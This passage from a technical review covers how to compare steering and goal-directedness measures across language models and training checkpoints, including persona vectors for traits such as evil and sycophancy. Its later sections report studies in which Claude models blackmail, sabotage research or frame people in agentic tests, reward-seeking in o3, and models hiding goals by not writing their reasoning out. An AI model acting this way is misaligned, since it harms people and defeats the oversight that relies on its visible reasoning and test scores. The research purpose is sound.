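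In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B, and 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure. B works for all of these patients, and A works for half of them. Suppose a second drug gives every patient that blood pressure. The data doesn't show how the treatments would work for the other 60%, so B might work for anywhere from 40% to 100% of all patients, and A for anywhere from 20% to 80%. The AI's expected advantage for B therefore lies between −0.4 and +0.8, and two world models that fit the data equally well can lead it to opposite choices.

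The range widens if the AI has learned a slightly different goal. If treatments that succeed by the doctors' standard also succeed by the AI's standard at least 90% of the time, the advantage for B lies between −0.64 and +0.82. If the relation between the two standards is unknown, the advantage could be anything from −1 to +1, and the observations would provide no evidence about the AI's choice.

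Bellot and colleagues also show that the range narrows when researchers observe the agent in more environments or make assumptions about the structure of its world model. They attribute the remaining uncertainty to a lack of information about the agent's internal mechanisms, which interpretability could help provide. If researchers could read from the medical AI's activations what it expects to happen to the other 60% of patients, they could predict its choice. But they would first have to show that changing this expectation changes the choice.

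## Comparing the numbers between models

Researchers often want to know which of two models pursues a goal more strongly, or whether a drive gets stronger as models get larger. Most of the methods described so far produce numbers for one model at a time. Comparing those numbers between models requires a common unit for the size of an intervention and a common scale for its effect on behavior.

### Units of steering strength

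If researchers scale a steering vector v to length 1, a coefficient α of 10 adds a vector of length 10, which can be large relative to one model's activations and negligible relative to another's. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) steered three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The typical length, or norm, of the activation vectors was about 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma. An added vector of length 10 is therefore about as long as a typical activation vector in Llama, but only about 0.025% as long in Gemma.

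A common steerability score, which Braun used to rank behaviors, has the same problem. The score is the slope of a straight line fitted to the log-odds at several values of α. Making v ten times longer would make the slope ten times steeper without changing v's direction.

In an invented example, a push of length 10 raises the log-odds of some choice by 2 in model A and by 1 in model B. The typical activation norm is 50 in A and 200 in B. Along the steering direction, the average activations in two contrasting conditions differ by 10 in A and by 5 in B. If both models respond linearly, the rise in log-odds per unit is:

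| Unit of steering | Model A | Model B | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | A, by a factor of 2 |
| 1% of the activation norm | 0.1 | 0.2 | B, by a factor of 2 |
| One natural difference | 2.0 | 0.5 | A, by a factor of 4 |

Length alone is the hardest of these to justify. Norm fractions make more sense because most transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it, so the effect of a push depends on its size relative to the rest of the stream. The natural difference is the most relevant to ordinary behavior because the model produces it without intervention. But its size depends on the two conditions compared. A more extreme pair of prompts would increase both the natural difference and the effect per unit.

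The last two units can differ greatly in size. In the vision-language model studied in *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), activations had norms of 244 to 391, while the differences between emotional and neutral inputs had norms of 33 to 59. A push as long as the activation vector would have been about seven times as large as those differences.

### An audit of 17 models

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) examined how such choices affect comparisons among 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They steered the models toward concepts such as Paris. For Paris, the direction d was the average activation on sentences about Paris minus the average on neutral sentences.

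Wu and colleagues added d with the same coefficient, at a fixed layer, in five Qwen3 models (0.6 to 14 billion parameters) and measured the probability of the target's first token. With this method, steering seemed to become steadily more effective as model size increased. But the length of d ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation norm across the Qwen3 series, with no clear relation to model size.

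They then made every push a fixed fraction c of the norm:

h′ = h + c‖h‖d̂

Here h is the activation vector, ‖h‖ is its norm, and d̂ is d scaled to length 1. They also changed the readout to the log-probability of words for the target concept, such as Paris, minus that of words for a control, such as Tokyo.

To choose the operating point (layer and strength), three layers and five strengths were tried on 18 of 24 concepts, and the best combination was scored on the other six. This was repeated until every concept had been tested. A concept passed if its direction favored the target, the control's direction favored the control, and random directions favored neither.

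| Qwen3 model | Pass rate at a fixed operating point | Pass rate with held-out selection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1.7B | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 4B | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| 8B | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 14B | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The fixed setting added a vector as long as the activation vector two thirds of the way through each network. Every model did better when the vector was added about 80% of the way through. Part of the scatter in the results at the fixed setting may be chance, because those results appear to come from only eight concepts.

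At a fixed steering strength, models can also be at different stages of their response. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves for a simplified language model that the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls as steering gets stronger. The position of the peak depends on the prompt, so at the same strength, one model may still be approaching its peak while another is past it. Held-out selection avoids this problem but gives each model its best setting, so the search must be equally thorough in every model.

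With the corrected method, the steering effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling of model size, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.11 to +0.73. The rise was therefore no longer statistically significant, although steering still worked at every size. This interval reflects only uncertainty about the choice of concepts. The five models' average effects were 9.4, 17.2, 6.9, 13.2 and 13.1, and an ordinary regression on these averages gives an interval of roughly −3.7 to +4.3, so a substantial rise or fall with size remains possible.

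The test by Wu and colleagues also doesn't establish which correction removed the trend. They varied the unit and the operating point separately and found no significant trend in any of the four combinations. Raw units at a fixed operating point came closest to a significant trend, with a slope of 0.22 and an interval of −0.02 to +0.62. They conclude that correcting the unit, the operating point or the readout is enough to remove the trend. But all four combinations already used the better readout, so the test supports this conclusion only for the readout.

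The raw coefficient is also less arbitrary than the audit suggests. Wu and colleagues hadn't rescaled d, so a coefficient of 1 was the full difference between the model's activations on concept sentences and on neutral ones, which is the natural-difference unit from the example above. The range of 12% to 27% shows that this unit and the norm fraction can disagree by a factor of 2.25, but not that either is wrong. Even the weakest push in the search, 25% of the norm, was about one to two natural differences long, so the results describe how well researchers can control these models more than how the models behave on their own.

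The audit steered concepts rather than goals, and mentioning Paris more often isn't the same as pursuing an outcome. In Qwen3-8B, steering had an average effect of 20.4 for objects but 7.5 for abstractions such as freedom, which are probably more similar to a goal like avoiding harm.

Earlier results conflict on how model size affects steering. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) reports that steering gets weaker in larger models. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports an effect that grew about 3.4-fold as Pythia models got larger, then leveled off between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The two studies differ in model family and readout, so they don't show whether size itself strengthens or weakens steering.

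### Where norm fractions fail

A single typical norm is a poor reference if norms vary widely within a model. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) measured the norm at the last token of many prompts, at a layer three quarters of the way through each of seven models. Its standard deviation was 6% to 9% of the mean in the Llama and Qwen models but 53% in Gemma-2-9B. They suspect the cause is where Gemma's architecture applies normalization.

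If activation vectors have a mean norm of 100 and a standard deviation of 53, a push of length 10 is 21% of the norm of a vector one standard deviation below the mean and 6.5% of the norm of a vector one standard deviation above it. If the standard deviation is 8, the two percentages are 11% and 9%.

The variation also depends on which tokens are measured. On generated text, it was 21% in Gemma but 90% in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. When Aparin and Gaintseva pooled all prompt tokens, it was about 100% or more in every model, partly because the first token often has an unusual norm. The problem also differs between Gemma models. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) found variation of at most 15% in the later layers of eight models, including the smaller Gemma-2-2B.

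Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, instead scale the push to the norm of each token's activation. They write that the strength then has the same meaning at every layer and in every model. This solves the problem of variation within a model, but equal fractions can still have very different effects. Sadeghi and Becker found that a push of 10% of each token's norm in their Gemma-3 model disturbed predictions on unrelated text about 100 times as much as they intended, so they used 1%. A few very large activations may make up most of the norm, while later layers rely on much smaller ones.

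Norms can also change abruptly between layers. In a 2-billion-parameter model studied in *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the norm was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. Coefficients scaled by the norm were therefore 2.5 times as large at layer 24, and the model's output lost coherence.

Another problem is that adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of the activations. A push half as long as the activation vector turns it by 27 degrees and lengthens it by 12% if the two are at right angles. If they already point the same way, the push lengthens it by 50% without turning it at all. Aparin and Gaintseva therefore also tested pushes that bring every token to the same angle. To reach a cosine similarity of γ with the steering direction, the push needs a length of:

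α = r × [ γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c ]

Here r is the token's norm and c is its current cosine similarity. For r = 100 and γ = 0.3, the push has length 31.4 if c is 0 and 10.8 if c is 0.2.

There is good evidence that an activation's direction carries most of the relevant information. Probes detected truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity almost as well on activations scaled to the same length as on the original activations, and probes given only the norm were close to chance. But matching angles also removes natural differences between contexts, which are part of what a study of goal strength needs to measure.

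### Gains within a capability limit

Researchers can avoid choosing a unit by asking how far they can change a behavior before the model gets noticeably worse at other tasks. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, looks for the largest gain that satisfies such a limit:

maximize G(α), subject to C(α) ≥ −ε

G(α) is the change in the average probability of the answer that shows the behavior, with a change in the intended direction counted as positive. C(α) is the worst change in accuracy on three benchmarks, judged by the lower end of each 95% confidence interval. The permitted loss ε is 1, 3 or 5 percentage points.

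Raj steered four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters toward and away from seven behaviors, 56 combinations in all. The behaviors included survival instinct and corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown). These are closer to goals than the audit's concepts are. Raj chose each layer and coefficient on one set of questions and tested them on another. A setting passed if steering still worked and the loss stayed within the limit.

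| Permitted loss | Combinations with a nonzero coefficient | Passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The behavioral gains held up, averaging 0.125 on the original questions and 0.124 on the new ones. Most failures were on the capability limit, and sampling error probably explains some of them. Suppose steering changes 4% of the answers on a 1,500-question benchmark, half for the better and half for the worse. The true loss is zero, but the lower end of the confidence interval is about −1.0 points, so the setting narrowly fails the strictest limit.

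Average gains can also give a misleading ranking if they leave out cases where the best coefficient was zero. Over only the nonzero settings that Raj selected, the average gain was 0.168 in Llama 2, 0.163 in Mistral, 0.088 in Llama 3.1 and 0.081 in Qwen2.5. But with a permitted loss of 1 point, only 3 of Llama 2's 14 combinations had a nonzero coefficient, and none passed on the new questions. A fairer average would count the omitted cases as zero gain.

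The limit covers only the capabilities that researchers test. When the permitted loss was 3 points, accuracy on math problems fell by an average of 10.2 points, although each estimate used only 64 questions. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse, rose by 6.6%. Like the changes in persona ratings, the gain has less room to grow if a behavior is already common. It therefore measures how far researchers can move a behavior, not how strong the tendency already is.

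### Equal side effects

Sadeghi and Becker compare steering effects at an equal amount of disturbance to unrelated text. They measure the side effect K with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

K = average over neutral texts of Σ p₀(w) ln[ p₀(w)/p₁(w) ]

The sum runs over every possible next token w, where p₀(w) is the token's probability before steering and p₁(w) is its probability after. If two tokens each start with probability 0.50, a side effect of 0.002 nats corresponds to one of them rising to about 0.53, and 0.1 nats to one rising to about 0.71.

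Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, explain why this is a better budget than vector length. For a small push along v, the change in behavior at a side effect of K is approximately:

√(2K) × (v·g)/√(vᵀFv)

Here g describes how quickly the behavior changes as the activations move in each direction, and the matrix F describes how sensitive predictions on neutral text are to the same movements. Doubling the length of v doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the unit cancels.

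The formula also implies that the side effect grows with the square of the push's length, while the change in behavior grows in proportion to the length. Suppose the push of length 10 in the earlier example has a side effect of 0.008 nats in model A and 0.0005 in model B. To reach 0.002 nats in both, researchers would halve the push in A and double it in B. The change in behavior would then be larger in B (2) than in A (1).

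Sadeghi and Becker mainly used the method to compare directions within a model. At an equal side effect, steering with the best direction for detecting truthfulness changed the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering with the difference between average activations. For sentiment, the two kinds of direction steered about equally well. Researchers comparing models should therefore construct the vector the same way in each.

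The budget K ranged from 0.0013 to 0.0028 nats across the three models. Since effects grow with √K, rescaling the effects to a budget of 0.002 nats gives an approximate comparison between models for the difference vectors.

| Model | Truthfulness, reported | Truthfulness, rescaled | Sentiment, reported | Sentiment, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Qwen | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
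| Gemma | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Llama has the smallest effect for truthfulness and the largest for sentiment, so no single steerability score describes these models. The ranking also depends on the prompt. Removing an instruction and changing a separator lowered Gemma's truthfulness effect from 0.56 to 0.19, below that of the other two models.

The method equalizes only the side effects that researchers measure. Sadeghi and Becker measured side effects on the next token after 200 neutral sentences. Two pushes with equal side effects on that measure could still disrupt the task itself by different amounts.

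### Random directions and other controls

Researchers often compare a steering vector with a random direction to check whether its effect comes from general disruption, but one random direction is a weak control. In a story-writing experiment in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction shifted the measured outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two high steering strengths.

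Luo and colleagues tested 320 random directions in Qwen3-14B, each with a side effect of about 0.1 nats. None changed the log-odds of the measured answer as much as a vector against sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. That vector changed the log-odds by 4.23, while the top 5% of random directions changed them by at least 2.35. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles to any given vector, so exceeding their effect is fairly easy.

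A stricter control randomly swaps the two answers within each training pair before averaging the differences. This should remove the connection with the behavior, but a quarter of the shuffled vectors still had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real one. Four of the 320 shuffled vectors had a larger effect than the real vector, so it narrowly failed a 1% significance test. All four had similarities above 0.80. Across other layers and data sets in two Qwen models, the share of shuffled vectors with a similarity above 0.5 ranged from 15% to 48%, so the same control can be harder to pass in one model than in another.

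Controls can change how a comparison between models looks. The vectors that Shih and colleagues tested recovered 54% of the natural gain in Qwen and 82% in Llama. Three other structured vectors of the same length recovered 61% to 67% in Qwen, while no comparison vector recovered more than 9% in Llama. The result is specific to the intended task in Llama but not in Qwen, so the two percentages don't measure the same thing, and they don't show that both models use the same mechanism to different degrees.

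### When outputs become sharper

Even equal interventions can produce misleading numbers if one model's outputs are sharper than another's. Outputs sharpen when the gaps between the options' scores grow by a common factor, which makes the most likely option more likely. Suppose steering raises the probability of an option from 0.60 to 0.80, a shift of 0.98 in log-odds. If further training doubles every gap, the same steering raises the probability from 0.69 to 0.94, a shift of 1.96. The effect doubles even though the goal ranks the same against its alternatives. The same problem can affect comparisons between checkpoints of one model.

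Reporting probabilities reduces the distortion in this example, since the rise goes from 20 to 25 percentage points. But probabilities have little room to move as they approach 0 or 1, a problem that log-odds avoid. Researchers could also estimate how sharp each model's outputs are on unrelated choices and divide by that factor, though training may sharpen some kinds of choice more than others.

Another option is to divide the effect by that of a reference change in the same model. For a maze agent, the reference change could be making the path to the cheese one step longer. If deleting the cheese lowers the log-odds by 2 and one extra step lowers them by 0.1, deleting the cheese has 20 times the effect of an extra step. This ratio stays the same if both effects double. The reference change must be equivalent for both models being compared, and the ratio becomes unstable if the reference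 effect is small.

### Unexplained variation in logistic regression

Logistic coefficients can differ between models even when each context has the same effect in every model, because a coefficient reflects the size of an effect relative to the variation the regression leaves unexplained. Paul Allison described this problem in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (1999), and Carina Mood extended the warning in *Logistic Regression: Why We Cannot Do What We Think We Can Do, and What We Can Do About It* (2010).

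Suppose nearby cheese raises the log-odds of a choice by 2 for both agent A and agent B. Agent A's log-odds are 0 when the cheese is far away and 2 when it is near, which correspond to probabilities of 0.50 and 0.88. Agent B also responds to an unmeasured feature of the walls, which adds 2 to its log-odds in half the mazes and subtracts 2 in the other half.

| Agent B | Cheese far away | Cheese near |
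|---|---|---|
| Mazes where the walls add 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Mazes where the walls subtract 2 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Average over all mazes | 0.50 | 0.74 |

A regression that includes only cheese distance gives a coefficient of 2 for agent A but 1.05 for agent B, because an average probability of 0.74 corresponds to log-odds of 1.05. Agent B's coefficient shrinks even though the walls are unrelated to cheese distance. This is another reason the coefficients of the thirteen maze networks can't be used to rank their cheese goals. Log-odds calculated from success rates pooled over many tasks can shrink in the same way.

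Allison's remedy estimates how much the unexplained variation differs between groups, but it assumes that at least one coefficient is truly equal in both. Mood also discusses average changes in probability, which are 0.38 for agent A and 0.24 for agent B. These averages accurately describe how much behavior changes, but they depend on the mix of mazes and don't show that the effect within each maze is the same.

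With neural networks, researchers can measure this more directly by moving the cheese while keeping everything else in a maze the same, reading both probabilities from the network's output, and averaging the differences in log-odds. This gives 2 for both agents. However, someone has to construct matched mazes, and moving the cheese often changes several distances at once.

### What to hold fixed

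Comparing each metric between models requires the following conditions. Researchers need to measure and correct for anything they can't hold fixed.

| Metric | What to hold fixed between models |
|---|---|
| Choice rate or log-odds at a fork | The forks and their frequencies, the ability to reach either target, and the sharpness of outputs |
| Logistic coefficients | The features and their units, the contexts, and the amount of unexplained variation |
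| Removal effect | The role of the component, the kind of replacement, the contexts, and the amount of self-repair |
| Steering effect | The method for constructing the vector, the unit of strength, the search for an operating point, and the readout |
| Natural contribution | The role of the component, the contexts, and the readout |
| Gaps between fitted utilities | The options, the wording and order of questions, and the assumed distribution of noise |
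| Largest gain within a capability limit | The benchmarks and their sizes, the permitted loss, the search, and the starting rate of the behavior |
| Steering effect at an equal side effect | The neutral texts, the number of tokens measured, the budget, and the task prompts |
| Normalized path probability | The mazes, the targets, and the rule for choosing the size of the edit |
| Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) | The utility function, the number of decisions and options, and the agents' ability |
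| Performance relative to ability (GD) | The tasks, the prompts, and the effort models make on the separate ability tests |
| Reward-seeking gap | The documents and finetuning method, how well models absorb and recall the beliefs, the rival authority, the tasks, and the sharpness of outputs |

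## Following a goal through training

Researchers can also ask when a goal first appears in a training run, and whether later training strengthens or weakens it. Checkpoints from one run are easier to compare than separate models because they share an architecture and each is trained from the one before. However, training can change which direction in the activations represents a goal. Researchers can either extract a new direction at each checkpoint or use the same direction for all of them.

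### Fixed and re-extracted directions

Suppose a goal has one direction at an early checkpoint and another at a late one, with a cosine similarity of 0.6 between them. A push of standard relative strength along the current direction raises the log-odds of the goal's outcome by 2 in the early model and by 4 in the late one. If only the part of a push that lies along the current direction has any effect, the four combinations are:

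| | Applied to the early model | Applied to the late model |
|---|---|---|
| Direction extracted early | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Direction extracted late | 1.2 | 4.0 |

The measured effect doubles during training, from 2.0 to 4.0, when the direction is re-extracted. It rises only 20%, from 2.0 to 2.4, when the early direction is used throughout. With the late direction throughout, it more than triples, from 1.2 to 4.0.

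These results measure different things, so they don't conflict. Re-extraction measures how strongly behavior responds to the goal's current direction. A fixed direction measures the response to that direction alone, so a goal can appear to fade when its direction has only changed. If the late model's response to its own direction were only 2, the early direction's effect would fall from 2.0 to 1.2, even though the model would be as easy to steer as before.

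Measuring all four combinations separates a change in direction from a change in sensitivity. Here, dividing the product of the two carried-over effects by the product of the two re-extracted effects gives (2.4 × 1.2)/(2.0 × 4.0) = 0.36, which is the square of the cosine. A ratio near 1 would mean the direction had hardly changed in ways that affect behavior.

### Persona vectors during pretraining

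In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) used both approaches on the language model OLMo-3-7B. They chose 17 checkpoints from pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The checkpoints were taken after between 4.2 billion and 6.1 trillion tokens (pieces of words) of training, with more of them early on.

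The experiment covered four traits, evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor, which are only stand-ins for goals. A judge model rated short passages of text, and the experiment didn't test whether OLMo would act to bring about an outcome. Evil comes closest to a goal because its definition includes seeking to harm people, while humor is a style.

To extract a vector, the researchers gave each checkpoint a description of a character called Alex, who either had the trait or had its opposite. The model then continued a sentence such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". The judge scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers kept those that scored above 50 on both. The vector is the difference in average activations between the two kinds of continuation. For steering, they scaled the vector to 50% of each checkpoint's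 own activation norm (30% for humor), because the norms changed a lot early in training.

Working vectors appeared after about 13 billion tokens, or 0.22% of pretraining. The evil vector was close to its full effect by then, while the humor vector barely worked even at the end. Random directions and vectors made from shuffled labels had little effect at the five checkpoints where the researchers tested them. The real vectors' effects were 3 to 10 times as large.

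Steering affected answers unevenly. At the end of pretraining, steering toward evil raised the average rating by 11.2 points from a baseline of 1.5, with a standard deviation of 26.5. That is roughly what to expect if one answer in eight became thoroughly evil and the rest hardly changed.

### Early vectors in the finished model

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also applied vectors from pretraining checkpoints to the finished OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. Even very early vectors steered it, though vectors from later checkpoints generally worked better. Yet the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. The similarity rose steadily, and most of the change came early.

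A cosine of 0.3 is a real overlap, since random directions would be nearly at right angles. For evil, Moskvoretskii and colleagues added a vector 55% as long as the finished model's activations. At a cosine of 0.3, the vector's component along the final pretraining direction is 16.5% as long as those activations, which may be enough to steer the model by itself. The results are better evidence for a shared component than for their conclusion that the same direction persists through all of training.

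The low cosine might also exaggerate how much the model changed. If an early vector were the final direction plus a random error three times as long and at right angles to it, the cosine would be 0.32 even though the underlying direction had not changed. Such errors are more likely at early checkpoints, where fewer continuations pass the filter. Researchers could check for this by splitting the examples at each checkpoint in half and extracting a vector from each half. If those two vectors have a low cosine with each other, a low cosine with the final vector is weak evidence that training changed the direction.

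The prompts used to extract a vector matter about as much as the training stage. At the final pretraining checkpoint, evil vectors made from character descriptions, dialogues and stories had pairwise cosine similarities below 0.5, yet each vector raised evil ratings on all three kinds of prompt. Sadism also became more common among the evil continuations during pretraining, so a re-extracted vector can come to represent a somewhat different version of the trait.

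### The effect of post-training

OLMo's post-training has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically.

The researchers re-extracted vectors after each stage and found that SFT reduced the steering effect only for impoliteness, which fits the polite tone of SFT's example answers. The effects for evil and sycophancy fell at DPO. Vectors carried over from pretraining kept working through all three stages, but their effect also fell, mainly at DPO and slightly further during reinforcement learning. Both methods show the drop, so it can't be due only to the traits moving to new directions. The models became harder to steer toward these traits, but that doesn't show how much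 their unsteered behavior changed.

A rise in the evil effect after SFT is harder to interpret. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that vectors are easier to extract from models that follow instructions. This could explain the rise for re-extracted vectors, but not for carried-over ones, which all came from the base model. The researchers also switched to a chat format and retuned the steering strengths for the post-trained models, and either change could have raised the effect. The drop at DPO is more reliable because it comes from comparing post-trained models with each other.

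### When extraction fails

The pass rate, the study's term for the share of continuations that expressed a trait when the prompt called for it, generally rose during pretraining but did not track the steering effect. Some vectors from checkpoints with low pass rates steered as strongly as those from later checkpoints. The filter helps explain this, because even a checkpoint that expresses the trait in only one attempt out of ten yields a vector built entirely from successes. The vector depends on how the model's activations differ when it expresses the trait, not on how reliably it does so.

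Within one checkpoint, the pass rate also varied much more between kinds of prompt than the strength of steering did. Descriptions of Alex produced usable pairs of examples 72% of the time, stories 28% and dialogues 14%. The resulting vectors raised evil ratings by 12.8, 12.2 and 9.9 points respectively, averaged over the three kinds of test prompt.

The researchers couldn't build a vector at the earliest checkpoints because too few continuations were coherent or showed the trait. The directions therefore formed by the 0.22% mark at the latest, and possibly earlier. One way to test this would be to apply a later vector to those earliest checkpoints. The judge couldn't score incoherent text, but researchers could measure whether the vector raises the log-probability of an evil continuation relative to a harmless one.

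Extraction can also fail in a finished model that is capable of writing the examples. When Zeng and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20b for evil responses, it refused, so they had no positive examples. They then took a vector from a fine-tuned variant of the model and added it to the original, which then expressed the trait. The remaining refusals appeared in the model's reasoning. A study that relied only on re-extraction might have concluded that the direction disappeared during safety training.

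### Replication in Apertus-8B

Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the study on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data. They could extract vectors from the earliest checkpoint available, at 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of pretraining. This is consistent with the vectors forming early, but the checkpoint is too late to confirm the figure of 0.22%. The vectors also rotated less than in OLMo, probably because the checkpoints start later in training.

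Humor was easier to steer in Apertus than in OLMo, although its pass rate stayed very low until the last checkpoints. Most early vectors still worked on the finished model, and post-training suppressed the traits less. Evil was an exception, since vectors from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished model. The researchers steered that model toward evil at 30% of the norm, compared with 50% for sycophancy and 70% for impoliteness, so the weaker steering may be part of the reason. But early and late evil vectors were applied at the same strength, so strength doesn't explain why the late ones worked better.

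The results for evil within pretraining need similar care. A push of 50% made the early Apertus checkpoints incoherent, so the push was 20% up to 4.2 trillion tokens and 50% afterward. If the effect were proportional to the push, this change alone would multiply the measured effect by 2.5.

### A value readout before and after preference training

Researchers can measure how far a model's activations point along a fixed direction instead of steering with it. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) did this with a direction meant to track whether a model is on course to achieve its goal. They used 300 invented conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and the user replies +1 or −1. To compute the direction, they took the first paragraph after the assistant has discovered the rule and subtracted the average activations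 before the rule is satisfied from the average afterward.

Steering Qwen3-8B toward higher value made it backtrack less on math problems, while steering toward lower value made it backtrack more. The value direction therefore affects how readily the model sticks with an approach.

The researchers then used DPO to train 50 copies of the model, each to pick a particular word, such as "accordion", from lists of four or five options. On 160 new lists, they inserted each option as the model's answer and noted which scored highest on the axis. The trained word came first in 21% of trials before training and 36.2% afterward, and that rate rose in 44 of the 50 copies.

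The models' choices changed much more than this readout did. The models picked the trained word 27% of the time before training and 88% afterward, a shift of 2.99 in log-odds, compared with 0.76 for the readout. Someone who followed only the readout would get the direction of the change right but badly underestimate its size.

The axis may not measure how much a model prefers a word. When the researchers read the axis at the words in the user's list, the trained word's share rose only from 19.3% to 20.2% in ten copies. Steering the word in the list also didn't make the original model choose it more often. Jiang and colleagues interpret the axis as the model's confidence in its own course of action.

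They also tested a related direction, built by comparing paragraphs from before and after the first positive feedback. Its readout for the trained word rose in both the list and the answer, and steering along it increased how often the original model chose a word from 37.7% to 44.1%. These results make it a better candidate for measuring preference, though the steering test covered only ten words.

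Training on lists affected behavior in other contexts. In ordinary sentences, the value readout rose about 25 times as much for trained words as for other words. When the researchers told 20 of the models to use their trained word in function and variable names, the models wrote shorter code with fewer comments, much as steering toward high value had done. In models trained to avoid a word, using that word had the opposite effect.

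The absence of a trend along a fixed axis can be misleading. In the finished Qwen3-8B, 33% of the chat prompts in the highest-scoring quarter asked the model to extract information from a text, compared with 0% in the lowest quarter. The base model showed no such trend, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that post-training created it. But the base model might represent value along a different direction, which an axis built from the finished model would miss. Building a second axis from the base model would test this.

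### Does a trained disposition carry over?

A disposition can change in the situations used for training and stay much the same elsewhere. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this with tests in which a model acts as an agent and could advance its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average. They trained it further on several sets of data:

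| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More dilemmas with explanations | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

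Training on dilemmas similar to these tests cut misbehavior on them from 22% to 1%, a very large shift of 3.3 in log-odds, but did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. The measured change in the disposition therefore depended heavily on the contexts tested. The model trained on advice did better on the audits, although its training conversations looked nothing like the tests.

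The advice data also worked because Claude had rewritten each answer before training to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19%, hardly better than with no further training.

These results are a problem for anyone who uses the same test to track a disposition throughout training. Once developers train a model on situations like those in the test, its score may fall only because of what it learned about the test. According to Kutasov and colleagues, this happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its blackmail rate was close to zero after training on similar dilemmas, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those it was trained on. The two models differ in other ways, so the controlled experiments are stronger evidence.

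Kutasov and colleagues also checked whether an improvement lasts. They trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. In a separate test on a smaller model, the benefits of constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning. But the reinforcement learning tasks were meant to make the model less harmful, so the test doesn't show whether the benefits would last through training that rewarded harmful behavior.

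Training can improve behavior beyond the benchmarks it targets. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimized for, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, which may have discouraged fixes that work on only one.

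Still, Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a general assessment by Anthropic's interpretability team rather than a measured rate, but it agrees with the experiments on similar dilemmas. A study of how a goal develops therefore needs to keep some contexts out of training throughout.

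### Which measures survive a change of checkpoint

Behavioral measures transfer most easily between checkpoints because they don't depend on where a network represents a goal. The belief experiments on o3, for example, found growing reward-seeking without extracting any direction. Measures based on directions can reveal changes that behavior doesn't show, but they need more checks.

| Measure | What it needs at each checkpoint |
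|---|---|
| Choices in a fixed set of situations | Situations that never enter training, and a separate test of ability |
| Gap between copies with opposite beliefs | Equal absorption and recall of the documents |
| Steering with a re-extracted direction | Enough usable examples, and agreement between separate extractions |
| Steering with a fixed direction | A comparison with re-extracted directions, to detect rotation |
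| Readout along a fixed direction | The same comparison, and a contrast between situations within each checkpoint |
| Mentions of a goal in written reasoning | A stable tendency to write the reasoning out |

The contrast within each checkpoint matters because average activations can drift for reasons unrelated to the goal, as the key-collecting agent's channels did even within a single game. For newer models, mentions of the goal in written reasoning are the least reliable measure. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a goal could disappear from the text while still affecting behavior just as much.

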